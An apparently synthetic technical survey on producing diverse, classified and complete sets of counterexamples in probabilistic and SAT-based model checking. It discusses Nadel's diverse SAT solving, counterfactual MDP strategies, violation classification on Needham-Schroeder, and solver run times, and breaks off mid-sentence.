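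This greedy method may miss the best list. Suppose an engineer wants two of the three minimal counterexamples. Starting from {b, d}, the greedy method gets a distance of 3, although {a} and {b, e, f} are 4 apart. However, the smallest distance in its list is always at least half the best possible. Suppose the best list of n results has a smallest distance of D. Each greedy choice can be closer than D/2 to at most one member of that list, because any two such members would be less than D apart. So as long as the greedy method has made fewer than n choices, some member is at least D/2 from all of them, and the next choice must be at least that far away too. The argument works for both Hamming and Jaccard distance, but it requires every step to find the farthest result, which is itself a hard problem.

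### Steering a SAT solver towards different solutions

The most direct experiments on diversity concern propositional formulas. In *Generating Diverse Solutions in SAT*, Nadel studied how to find a set number of solutions that differ as much as possible. The problem came from hardware verification at Intel, where some failures lie too many steps away for a bounded search to reach. The engineer names intermediate events, and the tool advances towards the failure along several paths. If the paths are all alike, the tool may miss a bug.

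Nadel measures diversity by the sum of the Hamming distances, divided by the number of variables q and the number of pairs of solutions. If a variable u is 1 in $p_u$ of m solutions and 0 in the other $n_u$, it adds $p_u n_u$ to the sum, so

$$Q = \frac{\sum_u p_u n_u}{q \cdot m(m-1)/2}.$$

For the three minimal counterexamples of the small MDP, each pair except c adds 2 to the sum, so Q = 10/18 ≈ 0.56. As a solver finds solutions, it can update how many set each variable to 1 and how many set it to 0. The product of these two counts is largest when the variable is 1 in half of the solutions, so Q cannot exceed about 0.51 for any list of 100 solutions.

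High diversity is different from random sampling. If a formula is always true, the two assignments "all 1" and "all 0" are as far apart as possible, but a program that always returns these two is useless as a sampler.

All of Nadel's algorithms run the solver once and restart the search after each solution, keeping what the solver has learned. They change only how it chooses values for variables, without adding distance constraints. The basic guided algorithm gives a variable the value it has had less often so far. If the variable was 1 in seven of ten solutions, choosing 0 adds 7 to the sum of distances between solutions, while choosing 1 adds only 3.

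This rule is applied to one variable at a time, but choosing 0 may force many other variables to take their usual values, which loses more diversity than it gains. A second algorithm therefore tries both values, uses unit propagation to find what each one forces, and keeps the value with the better total across all the variables set. Because this is slow, the solver returns to the basic rule after a set number of contradictions and uses the second algorithm again after the next solution. Other variants also change which variable the solver decides next, picking either the one whose past values are most unevenly split between 0 and 1 or one at random.

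The tests used 66 formulas from Intel's verification work, with 213,047 variables and 738,862 clauses on average. For 100 solutions, the basic guided algorithm scored 0.195 and took 159 seconds on average. Relative to that, some of the others performed as follows:

| How the solver guesses | Diversity | Run time |
|---|---|---|
| random values | 0.98 | 1.41 |
| less frequent value (basic) | 1 | 1 |
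| basic, most lopsided variable of one clause first | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| tries both values until 100 contradictions | 1.09 | 1.47 |
| the same, then lopsided variables from at least ten clauses | 1.11 | 1.66 |
| tries both values until 1,000 contradictions | 1.11 | 3.47 |
| tries both values until 10,000 contradictions | 1.11 | 7.63 |
| both values until 100, then 30% random variables | 1.12 | 4.65 |

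The first 10% of extra diversity increases the run time by about two thirds, and the next percent or two multiplies it several times. Small lists take less extra time to improve. For ten solutions, trying both values until 100 contradictions had occurred added 3.6% to the diversity and 3.3% to the run time.

These figures include every variable of the formula, so a variable unrelated to the failure can raise the score, as c does in the small MDP. Nadel measured only diversity and run time, not whether the more diverse paths led to more bugs.

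*DiverSAT* (Liang, Zhou and Yin, 2025) presents a newer program for the same problem, which keeps generating solutions after it has collected the required number. A new solution replaces the one with the lowest average distance to the rest if its own average is higher. If the sum hardly improves for 20 rounds, the program instead considers replacing the solution closest to the new one.

DiverSAT usually starts each solution from an assignment that favours the less frequent values. This assignment may violate some clauses, so the program flips variables one by one until the assignment satisfies them all. When several flips repair clauses equally well, the program prefers one that increases diversity.

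Liang and colleagues tested it on Intel's 66 formulas and 2,670 others, for lists of 10, 50 and 100 solutions. In all 17 classes of problem, its average sum of distances was higher than that of Nadel's most diverse method, but it usually took much longer. On the Intel formulas with 100 solutions, the sum was 28% higher and the average time rose from 433 to 1,026 seconds. In another class, the sum was 0.03% higher and the time rose from 1.9 to 578 seconds.

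Liang and colleagues wrote their own version of Nadel's method because they couldn't obtain the source code, and they built it on a different solver. That method also stops once it has enough solutions, while DiverSAT goes on replacing them, so the comparison doesn't show how well the older method would do with the same time. Because both programs optimize the sum, a high score doesn't rule out lists like the one with two pairs of near-copies.

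### Diversity among optimal solutions only

Padding stops being a problem if only minimal counterexamples may enter the list and distance merely decides among them. This two-stage scheme already exists in answer set programming, where one writes a problem as logical rules and a solver returns the sets of facts, called stable models, that solve it. Romero, Schaub and Wanko (2016), in *Computing Diverse Optimal Stable Models*, let the user state which solutions are preferable, and then look for n optimal solutions with the largest possible smallest distance. If the solutions were critical sets and the preference was for sets with no critical proper subset, the optimal solutions would be exactly the minimal counterexamples. (The formula for Hamming distance printed in the paper counts agreements, but the program code counts differences.)

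Romero and colleagues describe two exact methods. The first lists all optimal solutions and then picks the n most diverse. In the small MDP with n = 2, it would list the three minimal counterexamples and pick {a} and {b, e, f}. The second combines n copies of the problem into a single problem and optimises them together. They consider both methods impractical for most applications, because the list may be exponentially long and the combined problem has a very large search space.

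Their experiments therefore test approximations that build the list one solution at a time. The most thorough is the greedy method described above, which searches for the optimal solution farthest from all earlier ones. Those that need the least computation only influence how the solver guesses, as Nadel's algorithms do. The tests required four solutions to each of 816 problems, from areas such as timetabling and circuit diagnosis, with a limit of ten minutes.

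| Method | Problems finished | Average smallest distance |
|---|---|---|
| no attempt at diversity | 91% | 4.3% |
| prefers less frequent values | 57% | 2.8% |
| the same, and decides those variables first | 46% | 11.1% |
| farthest optimal solution | 18% | 12.3% |

The distances are percentages of the largest possible distance. Each average covers only the problems that the method finished, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. Romero and colleagues also compared the methods in pairs, on the problems that both had finished. The greedy method beat all 15 others on the smallest distance and on the sum. Preferring less frequent values beat none of the others on the smallest distance, though it is the basis of Nadel's best results. The preference alone seems too weak to lead the solver to a different optimum. It became one of the best methods when the solver also decided the affected variables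 first.

If superset blocking can list every minimal counterexample, the engineer can let it finish and then choose the most diverse ones. This needs no new constraints and avoids padding. If the list is too long to finish, the engineer has to accept either fewer finished searches or less diversity.

### Diverse repairs of a policy

The closest published method for MDPs looks for different ways to be safe. *Counterfactual Strategies for Markov Decision Processes*, by Kobialka, Gerlach and colleagues, starts from a strategy (a policy) that reaches an undesired state with a probability above some limit γ, and looks for the most similar strategy that brings the probability down to γ or below. *Counterfactual* refers to what would have had to be different for the outcome to change.

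In their loan application example, an impatient client applies without advice and often gives up when the bank asks for changes, so the probability of ending without a loan is 0.411. Changing one decision is enough to lower this to 0.2. When the application needs reworking, the client resubmits it with probability 0.86 instead of 0.3.

Suppose the policy in the small MDP always picks a, which is unsafe with probability 0.4, and γ is 0.3. The nearest safe policy picks a with probability 0.75 and c otherwise, because 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3. This makes one policy safe without changing the model, whereas a repair in the earlier sense removes pairs so that every policy is safe.

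The encoding has a variable $\sigma_{s,a}$ for the probability that the new strategy picks a in s, and a variable $p_s$ for the probability of reaching the undesired state from s. The central constraints are

$$p_s = \sum_a \sum_{s'} \sigma_{s,a}\, P(s,a,s')\, p_{s'} \qquad\text{and}\qquad p_{s_0} \le \gamma.$$

The MILP for critical sets avoids multiplying unknowns because its policy variables are 0 or 1. Here both $\sigma_{s,a}$ and $p_{s'}$ can be fractions, so their product makes the problem quadratic, and a local optimum may not be a global one.

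Kobialka and colleagues compare two strategies in each state s by computing $\Delta_s$, half the sum of the absolute differences between the strategies' action probabilities. $\Delta_s$ is 0 if the strategies choose actions with the same probabilities in s and 1 if they never pick the same action there. The objective adds the number of states where $\Delta_s$ isn't 0, the average of $\Delta_s$ and its maximum. In the loan example, $\Delta_s$ is 0.56 in one state and 0 elsewhere.

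For several strategies, the solver runs repeatedly and the objective gains a term for diversity:

$$\text{minimise } \; d(\sigma_0, \sigma) - 2 \det(D), \qquad D_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + d_{ij}},$$

where $\sigma_0$ is the original strategy, d the sum of the three quantities, and $d_{ij}$ the sum of $\Delta_s$ over all states for the strategies i and j. For two strategies, the determinant is $1 - 1/(1+d_{12})^2$. It is 0 if they are identical and approaches 1 as they move apart. In a longer list, two identical strategies give the matrix two equal rows and make the determinant 0, however different the others are.

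A determinant can therefore reveal near-copies that don't show up in the sum of distances. With Hamming distance as $d_{ij}$, the same formula gives about 0.54 for the list of four assignments above with two pairs of near-copies, and about 0.82 for the evenly spread list of four. But the determinant isn't linear, so one can't simply put it into the MILP for critical sets.

Kobialka and colleagues generated three diverse strategies for each of three models built from real records, two of loan applications and one of a service that tests programming skills. The later strategies were about as close to the original as the first one was, and each changed state-action pairs that the earlier ones hadn't. Finding a single strategy for these models took at most about five seconds. On models built from at least half of a set of music-streaming sessions, the solver timed out on every case that wasn't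 trivially satisfied or impossible. Kobialka and colleagues didn't test the diverse version on the streaming data.

Much of this carries over to violations. Their novelty check, the share of state-action pairs that no earlier result used, is easy to compute for counterexamples. It gives 1 for {a}, 1 for {b, d} and 2/3 for {b, e, f}. The counterexamples must be minimal, since otherwise the useless pair c would count as new. Comparing policies state by state can also count differences that don't matter. Two policies that both pick a in s0 but differ in s1 and s2 have a distance of 2, although neither policy ever reaches s1. The comparison would have to include only the states that the policies visit.

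An engineer with a safe controller might also look for the most similar policy that violates the requirement, to see how small a change would be dangerous. *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (2025) mentions related work on single paths through an MDP, where a counterfactual path may differ from the original in at most k actions. An engineer can combine this upper limit on the distance from actual behaviour with a lower limit on the distance between counterexamples.

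However, replacing $p_{s_0} \le \gamma$ with $p_{s_0} > \lambda$ isn't enough to find such policies. If a policy can loop forever, the equations for $p_s$ have several solutions, and the true probabilities are the smallest. An upper limit still works, because if any solution is at most $\gamma$, the true probability is too. But with a lower limit, the solver could choose a larger solution and report a violation that doesn't exist, so the encoding would again need the rank constraints of Wimmer and colleagues.

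## Can all violations be sorted into a short list of kinds?

Two traces can be far apart by any numerical distance and still fail for the same reason. Vick and colleagues therefore look for a few descriptions that together cover every violating trace. They call the traces that fit one description a class, and a set of classes that covers all violating traces a classification. The model checker can then block a whole class at a time.

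### Alice, Bob and Eve

In the running example, Alice and Bob send each other messages and Eve sees everything on the line. Each message is either plaintext or encrypted, and some are secret. Eve can always read plaintext. She works out the key from the first encrypted message, too late to read that message but in time to read all later ones. The requirement is that Eve never reads a secret message.

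The model has four states, which record whether Eve has the key and whether she has read a secret. There are eight possible messages, since each has one of two senders, is plaintext or encrypted, and is secret or not. If we cut off every trace at its first violation, there are 2 violating traces with one message, 20 with two and 104 with three. The total is unlimited, because Alice and Bob can exchange harmless plaintext for as long as they like.

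Eve can read a secret in only two ways. Either someone sends a secret in plaintext, or someone sends an encrypted secret after an earlier encrypted message. Of the 20 traces with two messages, 12 fail in the first way and 8 in the second.

### From one trace to a class

To find such classes automatically, the user supplies predicates, which are relations that can hold between values or positions in a trace. In the example they are "equals" and "comes earlier than". The method is again a loop:

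1. Ask the model checker for a violating trace that fits none of the descriptions found so far. If there is none, stop.
2. List every fact about the trace that the predicates can express. Join these facts with "and", and replace the fixed positions in them with "there are positions i, j, …".
3. Check that every trace of the model that fits this description violates the requirement. If a safe trace fits it too, give up, because the predicates are too weak.
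4. Drop the facts that this guarantee doesn't need.
5. Block the class by adding the negation of its description to the model, and go back to step 1.

At the end, the program removes any class that the other classes together already cover.

Suppose the first trace has Alice send an encrypted message that isn't secret, then an encrypted secret. The full description mentions that Alice sent both and that the first wasn't secret, so it fits few other traces. For step 4, the program combines the model, the description and the claim that the requirement holds. These contradict one another, and the SAT solver returns a minimal set of conditions that is still contradictory. Any fact outside that set is irrelevant. What remains is

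$$\exists\, i<j:\; \text{EveKey}@i = K \;\wedge\; \text{type}@j = \text{encrypted} \;\wedge\; \text{secret}@j,$$

where EveKey@i is the key Eve holds at position i and K is the key that Alice and Bob share. (In the paper, message j leads from state j to state j + 1. The condition i < j would then exclude every two-message trace of this kind, so the formula only works if each message has the number of the state it leads to.)

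The sender has dropped out, and so has everything about the first message except that it gave Eve the key. The blocking constraint now excludes infinitely many traces. The next trace must contain a plaintext secret, and step 4 reduces its description to

$$\exists\, i:\; \text{type}@i = \text{plaintext} \;\wedge\; \text{secret}@i.$$

With both classes blocked, the third search finds nothing.

The same predicates also permit a much worse result. One fact about the first trace is that Eve has read a secret by the end of it. This fact is the violation itself, so it alone guarantees one. If step 4 keeps only this fact, the loop ends with one class, "Eve has read a secret", which is correct and complete but useless. The published algorithm doesn't rule this out. One remedy is to exclude from the facts any variables that the requirement mentions.

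Superset blocking is a special case of this loop in which the only predicate is "this selector is 1" and critical sets replace violating traces. The description of a critical set is the list of its elements, so any set that fits it is a superset and is also critical. Dropping unneeded facts shrinks the set to a minimal counterexample, and negating the description gives the superset clause. The 42 critical sets of the small MDP therefore fall into three classes.

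### What the loop guarantees

Vick and colleagues prove that if the loop finishes, every violating trace belongs to a class and no safe trace does. The first part holds because the loop finishes only when the model checker finds no violation outside the classes, and the second holds because of the check in step 3.

They also prove that if the loop stops without finding a classification, none exists for those predicates. The description that failed the check contained every available fact about the trace. Any other description of that trace uses only some of these facts, so it also fits every safe trace that the failed one fits.

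The proof that the loop ends relies on each round removing at least one violating trace, so it assumes there are finitely many. It also assumes that the model has at least one safe trace. The example with Eve has infinitely many violating traces, and the loop ends there only because each class covers infinitely many of them. In practice, the program limits the length of the traces, which makes their number finite, but the classification is then complete only up to that length.

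The predicates themselves may be inadequate. In another of the paper's examples, a number starts at 1 and can go up by one, go down by one or stay the same at each step. The requirement is that it always equals 1. If "less than 1" is the only predicate, the loop can't describe a trace in which the number rises to 2, because descriptions cannot contain "not". Adding the predicate "greater than 1" gives two classes, one for each direction.

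A classification always exists if there are finitely many violating traces and equality is among the predicates. The proof gives each trace its own class by describing it completely, state by state, so 270,000 traces would produce 270,000 classes. The theorems therefore guarantee a complete list, but not a short one. Its length depends on how many facts step 4 can drop.

### One kind or two?

Even with fixed predicates, there can be several correct classifications. Suppose the user adds "not equal to 1" as a third predicate in the number example. A trace that drops to 0 now yields two facts, "less than 1" and "not equal to 1", and either alone guarantees a violation. If the solver keeps "not equal to 1", that class covers every violation. If it keeps "less than 1", the next trace rises to 2, and the solver can keep either "greater than 1" or "not equal to 1". The result is two classes if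 it keeps "greater than 1". If it keeps "not equal to 1" instead, the "less than 1" class becomes redundant and the program deletes it at the end.

So the number of kinds is one or two, depending on which facts the solver happens to keep. If rises and drops have different causes, two classes are more useful to an engineer, but the algorithm has no information about causes. For critical sets the answer is unique, because each minimal counterexample, taken as a set, forms its own class.

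Classes may also overlap. If the model keeps running after the first violation, Eve can read a plaintext secret and later an encrypted one, so the trace fits both descriptions. The conference paper describes the classes as partitioning the counterexamples, but in the journal version Vick and colleagues say, more accurately, that the classes cover them.

### Attacks on the Needham–Schroeder protocol

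Vick and colleagues tested the method on the Needham–Schroeder protocol, which lets two parties set up private communication over a network that an attacker can read. The protocol has two variants, both with known flaws. In the symmetric variant, a server hands out a shared key, and the attacker can exploit an old message by resending it (a replay attack). In the public-key variant, the attacker can sit between the two parties and relay their messages (a man-in-the-middle attack).

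The models total about 700 lines and have four participants: Alice, Bob, Eve and the server. The requirement is that Eve never learns the key Alice and Bob share. The prototype uses Alloy, a modelling tool that searches for traces up to a given length with a SAT solver. Each variant went through the loop twice, first with only the generic predicates "equals" and "comes earlier than", then with an added predicate that describes its known attack.

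When the researchers had Alloy list counterexamples one by one, it ran out of memory after about 270,000, so the total is higher. The loop returned two or three classes.

| Variant | Predicates | Classes | Time, up to 10 steps | Time, up to 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | generic | 2 | 8 s | 675 s |
| Symmetric | generic and replay | 3 | 10 s | 1,955 s |
| Public-key | generic | 2 | 12 s | 894 s |
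| Public-key | generic and man-in-the-middle | 3 | 101 s | 1,397 s |

The number of classes was the same at all five length limits tested. With a limit of 10 steps, Alloy's searches took less than half of the total time in every row, but with a limit of 100 they took over 90%. The work outside Alloy took longest with the man-in-the-middle predicate, about 95 seconds at either limit, because that predicate covers many steps at once.

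The reduction is impressive, but the generic classes aren't very informative. One of them contains the traces in which Alice sends a message and Eve later knows the shared key. Eve knowing the key is the violation itself, and step 4 should have dropped the part about Alice under the paper's definition of an irrelevant fact. Vick and colleagues concede that the description is abstract and omits how Eve gets the key.

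The third class in each variant does describe an attack, but only because the researchers wrote a predicate for an attack they already knew about. In the symmetric variant, the two generic classes cover all of this class's traces, so the program would delete it as redundant even though it is the most useful entry in the list. Users can switch off the redundancy check, according to the journal version of Vick and colleagues' paper.

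The case study therefore shows that the loop can sort a huge number of traces by attacks the user can describe in advance. It doesn't show that the loop can identify an unfamiliar attack. The sorting is still useful because the replay predicate contains nothing specific to this protocol, so a library of such predicates could work for many protocols. The tool also found that the public-key variant isn't vulnerable to replay attacks.

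### Classes taken from the requirement

The user doesn't need to supply predicates if the classes come from the requirement itself. *Counterexample Classification against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach for requirements on quantities that change continuously over time. One such requirement, for a simulated automatic transmission, is that the car stays below a speed of 90 and the engine below 4,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds. Each class contains the traces that violate a weaker requirement, such as the speed limit alone, and therefore also violate the original one.

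The researchers collected 30 violating traces by simulating the car with random inputs. Two broke only the speed limit and six only the engine limit, so the other 22 must have broken both. An engineer learns from this that both parts of the system need checking.

For more detail, the user can divide the 30 seconds into k segments, with boundaries that the program adjusts to each trace. The classes then also distinguish the order in which things go wrong. This requirement has $4^k$ classes, so there are 4 for k = 1 but 256 for k = 4, far more than the 30 traces. Many of these classes are nested, so one check can determine whether a trace belongs to several of them. Using this, Zhang and colleagues cut the time for k = 4 from over 10,000 seconds to under 2,000.

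Classes of this kind can be defined only by quantities that occur in the requirement. A stuck throttle and a faulty gearbox that both make the car go too fast would be in the same class, and no choice of k is guaranteed to separate them.

### Paths that differ only in their loops

For a probabilistic requirement, even a single counterexample may consist of so many paths that they need sorting. Andrés, D'Argenio and van Rossum, in *Significant Diagnostic Counterexamples in Probabilistic Model Checking* (2008), group the paths into sets that they call witnesses. In their example, a Markov chain goes left with probability 0.4 and right with probability 0.6. On either side it then waits in a state that it leaves for a bad state, with probability 0.5 at each step on the left and 0.01 on the right. The requirement limits the probability of reaching a bad state to 0.5, but the chain reaches one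 with probability 1.

The six most probable paths all go left and differ only in how long they wait. The most probable path on the right has a probability of 0.006. If paths are collected from most to least probable, it takes 26 to exceed the limit, 6 on the left and 20 on the right. No change on the left can bring the total within the limit, because the right side alone contributes 0.6, but an engineer who looks at the top of this list would start on the left. Grouped by direction, the paths form two witnesses, with probability 0.6 on the right and 0.4 on the left, and the right one is a counterexample by itself.

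The general rule uses strongly connected components, which are maximal groups of states that can all reach one another. Two paths belong to the same witness if they behave the same way outside these components. To compute the witnesses, one replaces each component with jumps from the states where a run can enter it to the states a run can reach on leaving it, and gives each jump the total probability of the paths it replaces. The new chain has no loops, so it has finitely many paths to a bad state. Each of these paths represents one witness and has the same probability as that witness. The shortest-path method of Han and colleagues then finds the most probable witnesses, and the user sees the most probable original path from each.

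Andrés and colleagues list five properties that witnesses should have:

- *Similarity*: the paths in one witness provide similar debugging information.
- *Originality*: different witnesses provide different information.
- *Accuracy*: more probable witnesses show behaviour that is more likely to contain the error.
- *Significance*: the probability of a witness is as close as possible to the limit.
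- *Finiteness*: there are finitely many witnesses.

The paper proves that there are finitely many witnesses and that no path belongs to two of them. The other properties are informal, and the argument for them relies on the idea that an engineer learns much the same thing from paths that differ only inside a component. The paper has no experiments to test this.

The idea is less convincing when a component is large. If a robot keeps returning to its charging station, nearly all its states may form one component, and all failures that leave this component at the same state count as one witness, whatever led to them. Andrés and colleagues argue that even in a chain where a single witness has probability 1, that witness is more informative than a long list of paths, because it suggests that the designer forgot a transition to a safe state. With a list of paths, the designer couldn't rule out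 that one of the probabilities is wrong.

Unlike a class of traces, a witness needn't violate the requirement by itself. The left-hand witness has a probability of only 0.4, which the limit allows. For an MDP, the method also considers only the most dangerous policy. In the small MDP, it therefore finds a single witness, the path through b and d, and misses the counterexamples {a} and {b, e, f}. One could combine the two methods, using blocking constraints to find the critical sets and witnesses to summarise the paths inside each.

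### 3,670 records in 785 groups

Large programs produce so many violations that tools often group them by a much simpler rule. *Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents BMC-Agent, in which language models write down what each function of a program assumes about its inputs and a model checker tests the function under these assumptions. The same error often appears in many violation records, so BMC-Agent groups the records by function and type of property, such as integer overflow, and examines only a few representatives of each group.

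On VibeOS, a small operating system written largely with the help of a language model, the checking system examined 600 functions. It merged 3,670 records into 785 groups, an average of just under five per group. After further checks, 161 combinations of function and property remained, and 43 candidates reached the final report. The researchers read the source code and confirmed 21 of these as bugs, in 13 functions.

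The grouping saves work, but 785 is not an estimate of the number of distinct causes. Most of the groups didn't lead to a confirmed bug, often because no caller could supply the necessary inputs. A group can also contain several causes. For example, two unrelated array accesses without bounds checks fall into the same group if they are in the same function. Sun and colleagues call the grouping coarse.

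Conversely, a single cause can produce violations in several groups. A missing length check may lead to an integer overflow and then to a write outside the array, which violate different types of property. For example, the function `fb_draw_char` in VibeOS has confirmed bugs in both the arithmetic and memory categories, but the published counts don't show whether one fix would remove both.

Sun and colleagues didn't measure how often either happens. They tested the system without three of its other components, but not without the grouping, so it is unknown whether the grouping hid any bugs.

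The risk depends on whether a representative is a false alarm or a real bug. If it is a false alarm, BMC-Agent adds an assumption that excludes it and checks the function again. The assumption acts like a blocking constraint for a whole class of inputs, and the new search can still find a real bug in the same group. If the representative is a real bug, the published algorithm records it and doesn't search again. The tool then finds a second bug in the same group only if another representative shows it, or if someone fixes the first bug and reruns the tool.

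## What does a more complete set cost in size and computing time?

A longer list of counterexamples takes more solver runs to produce and more time to read. Later counterexamples also tend to be larger, because a solver that minimises size returns the small ones first.

### Why later counterexamples are never smaller

Each new constraint only removes solutions, so the best remaining size, like the best remaining weight, never falls. If $m_k$ is the size of the smallest critical set that the constraints still allow in run k, then

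$$m_1 \le m_2 \le m_3 \le \dots$$

In the small MDP, the sizes are 1, 2 and 3. The argument applies to constraints of any form, including minimum distances and selectors set to 0.

The sets may not appear in order of increasing size if a run stops before it reaches the optimum. Suppose the first run in the small MDP hits its time limit when the best set it has found is {b, d}. The loop blocks {b, d}, the second run returns {a}, and the three sets then have sizes 2, 1 and 3.

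### A million counterexamples from forty pairs

Successive counterexamples may also stay the same size for a very long time. For example, a chain might have n stages with two actions in each, where both actions lead to the next stage with certainty and the last stage leads to the unsafe state. A run reaches the unsafe state as long as every stage keeps at least one action, so a minimal counterexample contains exactly one action from each stage. There are $2^n$ of these, all with n pairs. For n = 20 that is 1,048,576 counterexamples, which would take about 12 days to compute at one second each.

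Yet two of them, the one that takes the first action in every stage and the one that takes the second, together contain all 40 harmful pairs. Listing every counterexample is therefore a different goal from covering every harmful element, meaning every element that belongs to at least one minimal counterexample.

The number of counterexamples needed to cover every kind of failure depends on what counts as a kind. If all runs through the chain fail for the same reason, one counterexample is enough. But the cause may be a combination of actions in two stages, such as opening a gas valve in one and lighting a burner in the other. The two counterexamples above then miss half of the combinations, because they never combine the first action of one stage with the second action of another.

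Eight counterexamples are enough to show all four combinations of actions for every pair of stages. Number 1 takes the first action in every stage. In each stage, a different group of four from numbers 2 to 8 takes the second action, and the others take the first. There are 35 such groups, enough for the 20 stages. For any two stages, number 1 takes the first action in both. The two groups always overlap, so at least one counterexample takes the second action in both. Neither group contains the other, so the two mixed combinations also appear.

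Even the complete list needn't take 12 days. The chain has only 20 minimal repairs, each of which disables both actions of one stage, and the minimal counterexamples are the minimal hitting sets of these repairs. Liffiton and colleagues describe an older program, CAMUS, that uses the same relationship to find minimal contradictory sets of constraints. It first finds all the minimal correction sets, which correspond to repairs, in order of increasing size, then computes their hitting sets without calling the constraint solver again. On some test problems, CAMUS printed millions of minimal contradictory sets before MARCO had found its first. But CAMUS prints nothing until it has all the correction sets, and there can be exponentially many of those too.

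The number of counterexamples can grow even faster than in the chain. No minimal counterexample contains another, and Sperner's theorem, which Liffiton and colleagues cite for contradictory sets, limits any such collection over n elements to

$$\binom{n}{\lfloor n/2 \rfloor}$$

sets. For 40 elements, this is about 138 billion. A probabilistic model can reach the limit. Suppose one action has 40 equally likely outcomes, all of them different unsafe states, the threshold is 0.49, and every transition has its own selector. Any 20 transitions have a total probability of 0.5 and any 19 have 0.475, so every set of 20 is a minimal counterexample. If the selector stands for the whole action instead, there is only one counterexample, so an engineer who faces an endless list should first consider whether the elements are too fine.

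### How hard is it to find a smallest critical set?

The total computing time depends on both the number of runs and how long each run takes. Finding a minimal counterexample takes only about one model-checker run per element, but deciding whether a critical set of at most a given size exists is NP-complete.

Versions of this result differ in how they measure size. *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* shows that a smallest counterexample is hard to compute when its size includes its graph, the digits of its probabilities and a relation that links it to the original model. Wimmer, Jansen and colleagues, in *Minimal Counterexamples for Linear-Time Probabilistic Verification*, count states and show that the problem is NP-complete for MDPs. They left the question open for Markov chains, and Funke and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete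 even for Markov chains without loops. Deciding which parts of a model to combine is therefore hard even when there are no cycles and no policy to choose.

Even a perfect solver would need exponential time on the chain just to print the complete list. A fairer measure compares the running time with the length of the output. Liffiton and colleagues mention a method, Dualize and Advance, that lists contradictory sets and correction sets together. With a suitable algorithm for hitting sets, its worst-case time is less than exponential in the size of the output. MARCO has no such guarantee, because each of its rounds begins with a SAT search that may take exponential time. In practice, however, MARCO was much better at producing some results early.

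Worst-case theorems give little information about how long a particular model will take. Wimmer and colleagues ran the MILP solver Gurobi on standard test models, using one processor thread and a one-hour time limit. The table shows five of their results, each with the best combination of redundant constraints. The file transfer model is a Markov chain and the others are MDPs.

| Model | States | States in the smallest critical set | Time |
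|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching agreement by coin flips, 2 processes | 272 | 15 | 2,167 s |
| Electing a leader, 3 processes | 364 | between 27 and 66 | over 1 hour |
| Electing a leader, 4 processes | 3,172 | between 10 and 215 | over 1 hour |
| File transfer over an unreliable network | 21,509 | 3,263 | 19 s |
| Sharing a network channel, 2 processes | 66,718 | 415 | 2,364 s |

The number of states is a poor guide to computing time. The solver finished the channel-sharing model but not the smaller leader election model, although the channel-sharing model has over 180 times as many states. One likely reason is that the channel-sharing model hardly branches, with 66,788 transitions for 66,718 states.

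The encoding and the threshold also affect computing time. For one requirement on a different leader election protocol, adding redundant constraints reduced the time from 507 seconds to 3. On a model of an anonymity protocol with 18,817 states, the solver took 43 seconds to find a smallest critical set for a threshold of 0.1. For most thresholds from 0.23 upwards, it didn't finish within five hours.

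These times are for a single counterexample. Ten from the coin-flipping model would take about six hours if the later runs took no longer than the first. A few blocking constraints add little solving time, since each is one more row in a problem that may already have thousands, but a long list of them slows the solver down. Asking for diversity also takes extra time, as the experiments with SAT solvers showed.

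### Solve times for models of a learning agent

Ji and Filieri build much smaller models from an agent's experience. They solved the MILPs with Gurobi 9.1.0 on a MacBook Air with an M1 processor and 8 GB of memory. In an offline phase, the agent trains on simulated counterexamples instead of acting in its real environment. The last column of the table is the mean time multiplied by the mean number of counterexamples, so it is only a rough estimate.

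| Environment | Abstract states | Mean time per MILP (± standard deviation) | Counterexamples per offline phase | Estimated solving time per phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiscreteGrid | 30 | 0.08 ± 0.06 s | 6 | 0.5 s |
| FrozenLake8x8 | 50 | 0.71 ± 0.98 s | 11 | 8 s |
| HybridGrid | 41 | 2.31 ± 3.94 s | 19 | 44 s |
| MarsRover | 149 | 3.87 ± 4.07 s | 21 | 81 s |

Here too, the number of abstract states doesn't determine the solving time. HybridGrid has fewer abstract states than FrozenLake8x8, but its MILPs took more than three times as long on average. In three of the four environments, the standard deviation of the solving time is larger than the mean, which suggests that a few difficult problems take up much of the total solving time.

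An extra minute or so per phase is acceptable, especially since an offline phase starts only when the agent has violated its safety requirement too often. But the figures come from models with at most 149 states, and each is an average over all the problems in an environment. They don't show whether the twenty-first counterexample took longer to find than the first, which one would need to know to predict how long a longer list would take to compute.

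The counts also do not measure how many counterexamples the models have. Ji and Filieri limit the number per phase because generating all of them could take too long for large models, and their way of setting selectors to 0 can miss some even when the limit has not been reached.

They also point out that counterexample generation can run in parallel. A plain blocking loop is harder to parallelize because each run depends on the result of the previous one. Branching over exclusions divides more easily, because separate branches can run on separate processors.

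### What near-optimal solutions gain and lose

Ji and Filieri suggest accepting somewhat larger counterexamples to save computing time. The comparison by Wimmer and colleagues also included DiPro and COMICS, two programs that build critical sets by heuristic search without trying to prove that a result is the smallest. For the channel-sharing model in the table, DiPro found a critical set of 518 states in about 4 seconds, while the MILP solver needed 2,364 seconds to find the smallest, which has 415. For the coin-flipping model, DiPro found a set of 25 states in under a second, and the solver took 2,167 seconds to find the smallest, which has 15.

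Heuristic results can be much worse than that. On an anonymity model with about 830,000 states, DiPro's best-first search returned a set of 1,260 states after 10 seconds, and COMICS returned one of 591 states after 4 seconds. The MILP solver ran out of time after an hour, but the best set it had found contained only 270 states. If an hour is available, an exact search can find a smaller set than a heuristic even if it doesn't finish.

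An interrupted MILP solver also reports a lower bound on the size of the smallest set. For a second requirement on the same anonymity model, it had found a set of 1,995 states and proved that at least 1,710 were necessary, so the set is at most 17% larger than the smallest. For the larger leader election model, it had found a set of 215 states but proved only that at least 10 were necessary, so the set could be up to 21.5 times as large as the smallest.

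For the largest models, heuristics may be the only option. In *Counterexamples for Expected Rewards*, Quatmann, Jansen and colleagues study requirements that limit an expected quantity, such as the average number of messages a protocol sends. Their MILPs often gave a minimal or nearly minimal result within seconds. Best-first search could handle models with 10 million states, but its results were larger than those of a path-searching heuristic.

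A near-optimal set is still critical, so the failure it shows is real in the model. It may contain unnecessary elements, but these can be removed afterwards with a model checker. The order by size also survives in a weaker form. Suppose each run may stop when its result is at most a fraction g larger than the optimum. If the loop returns C before D, then

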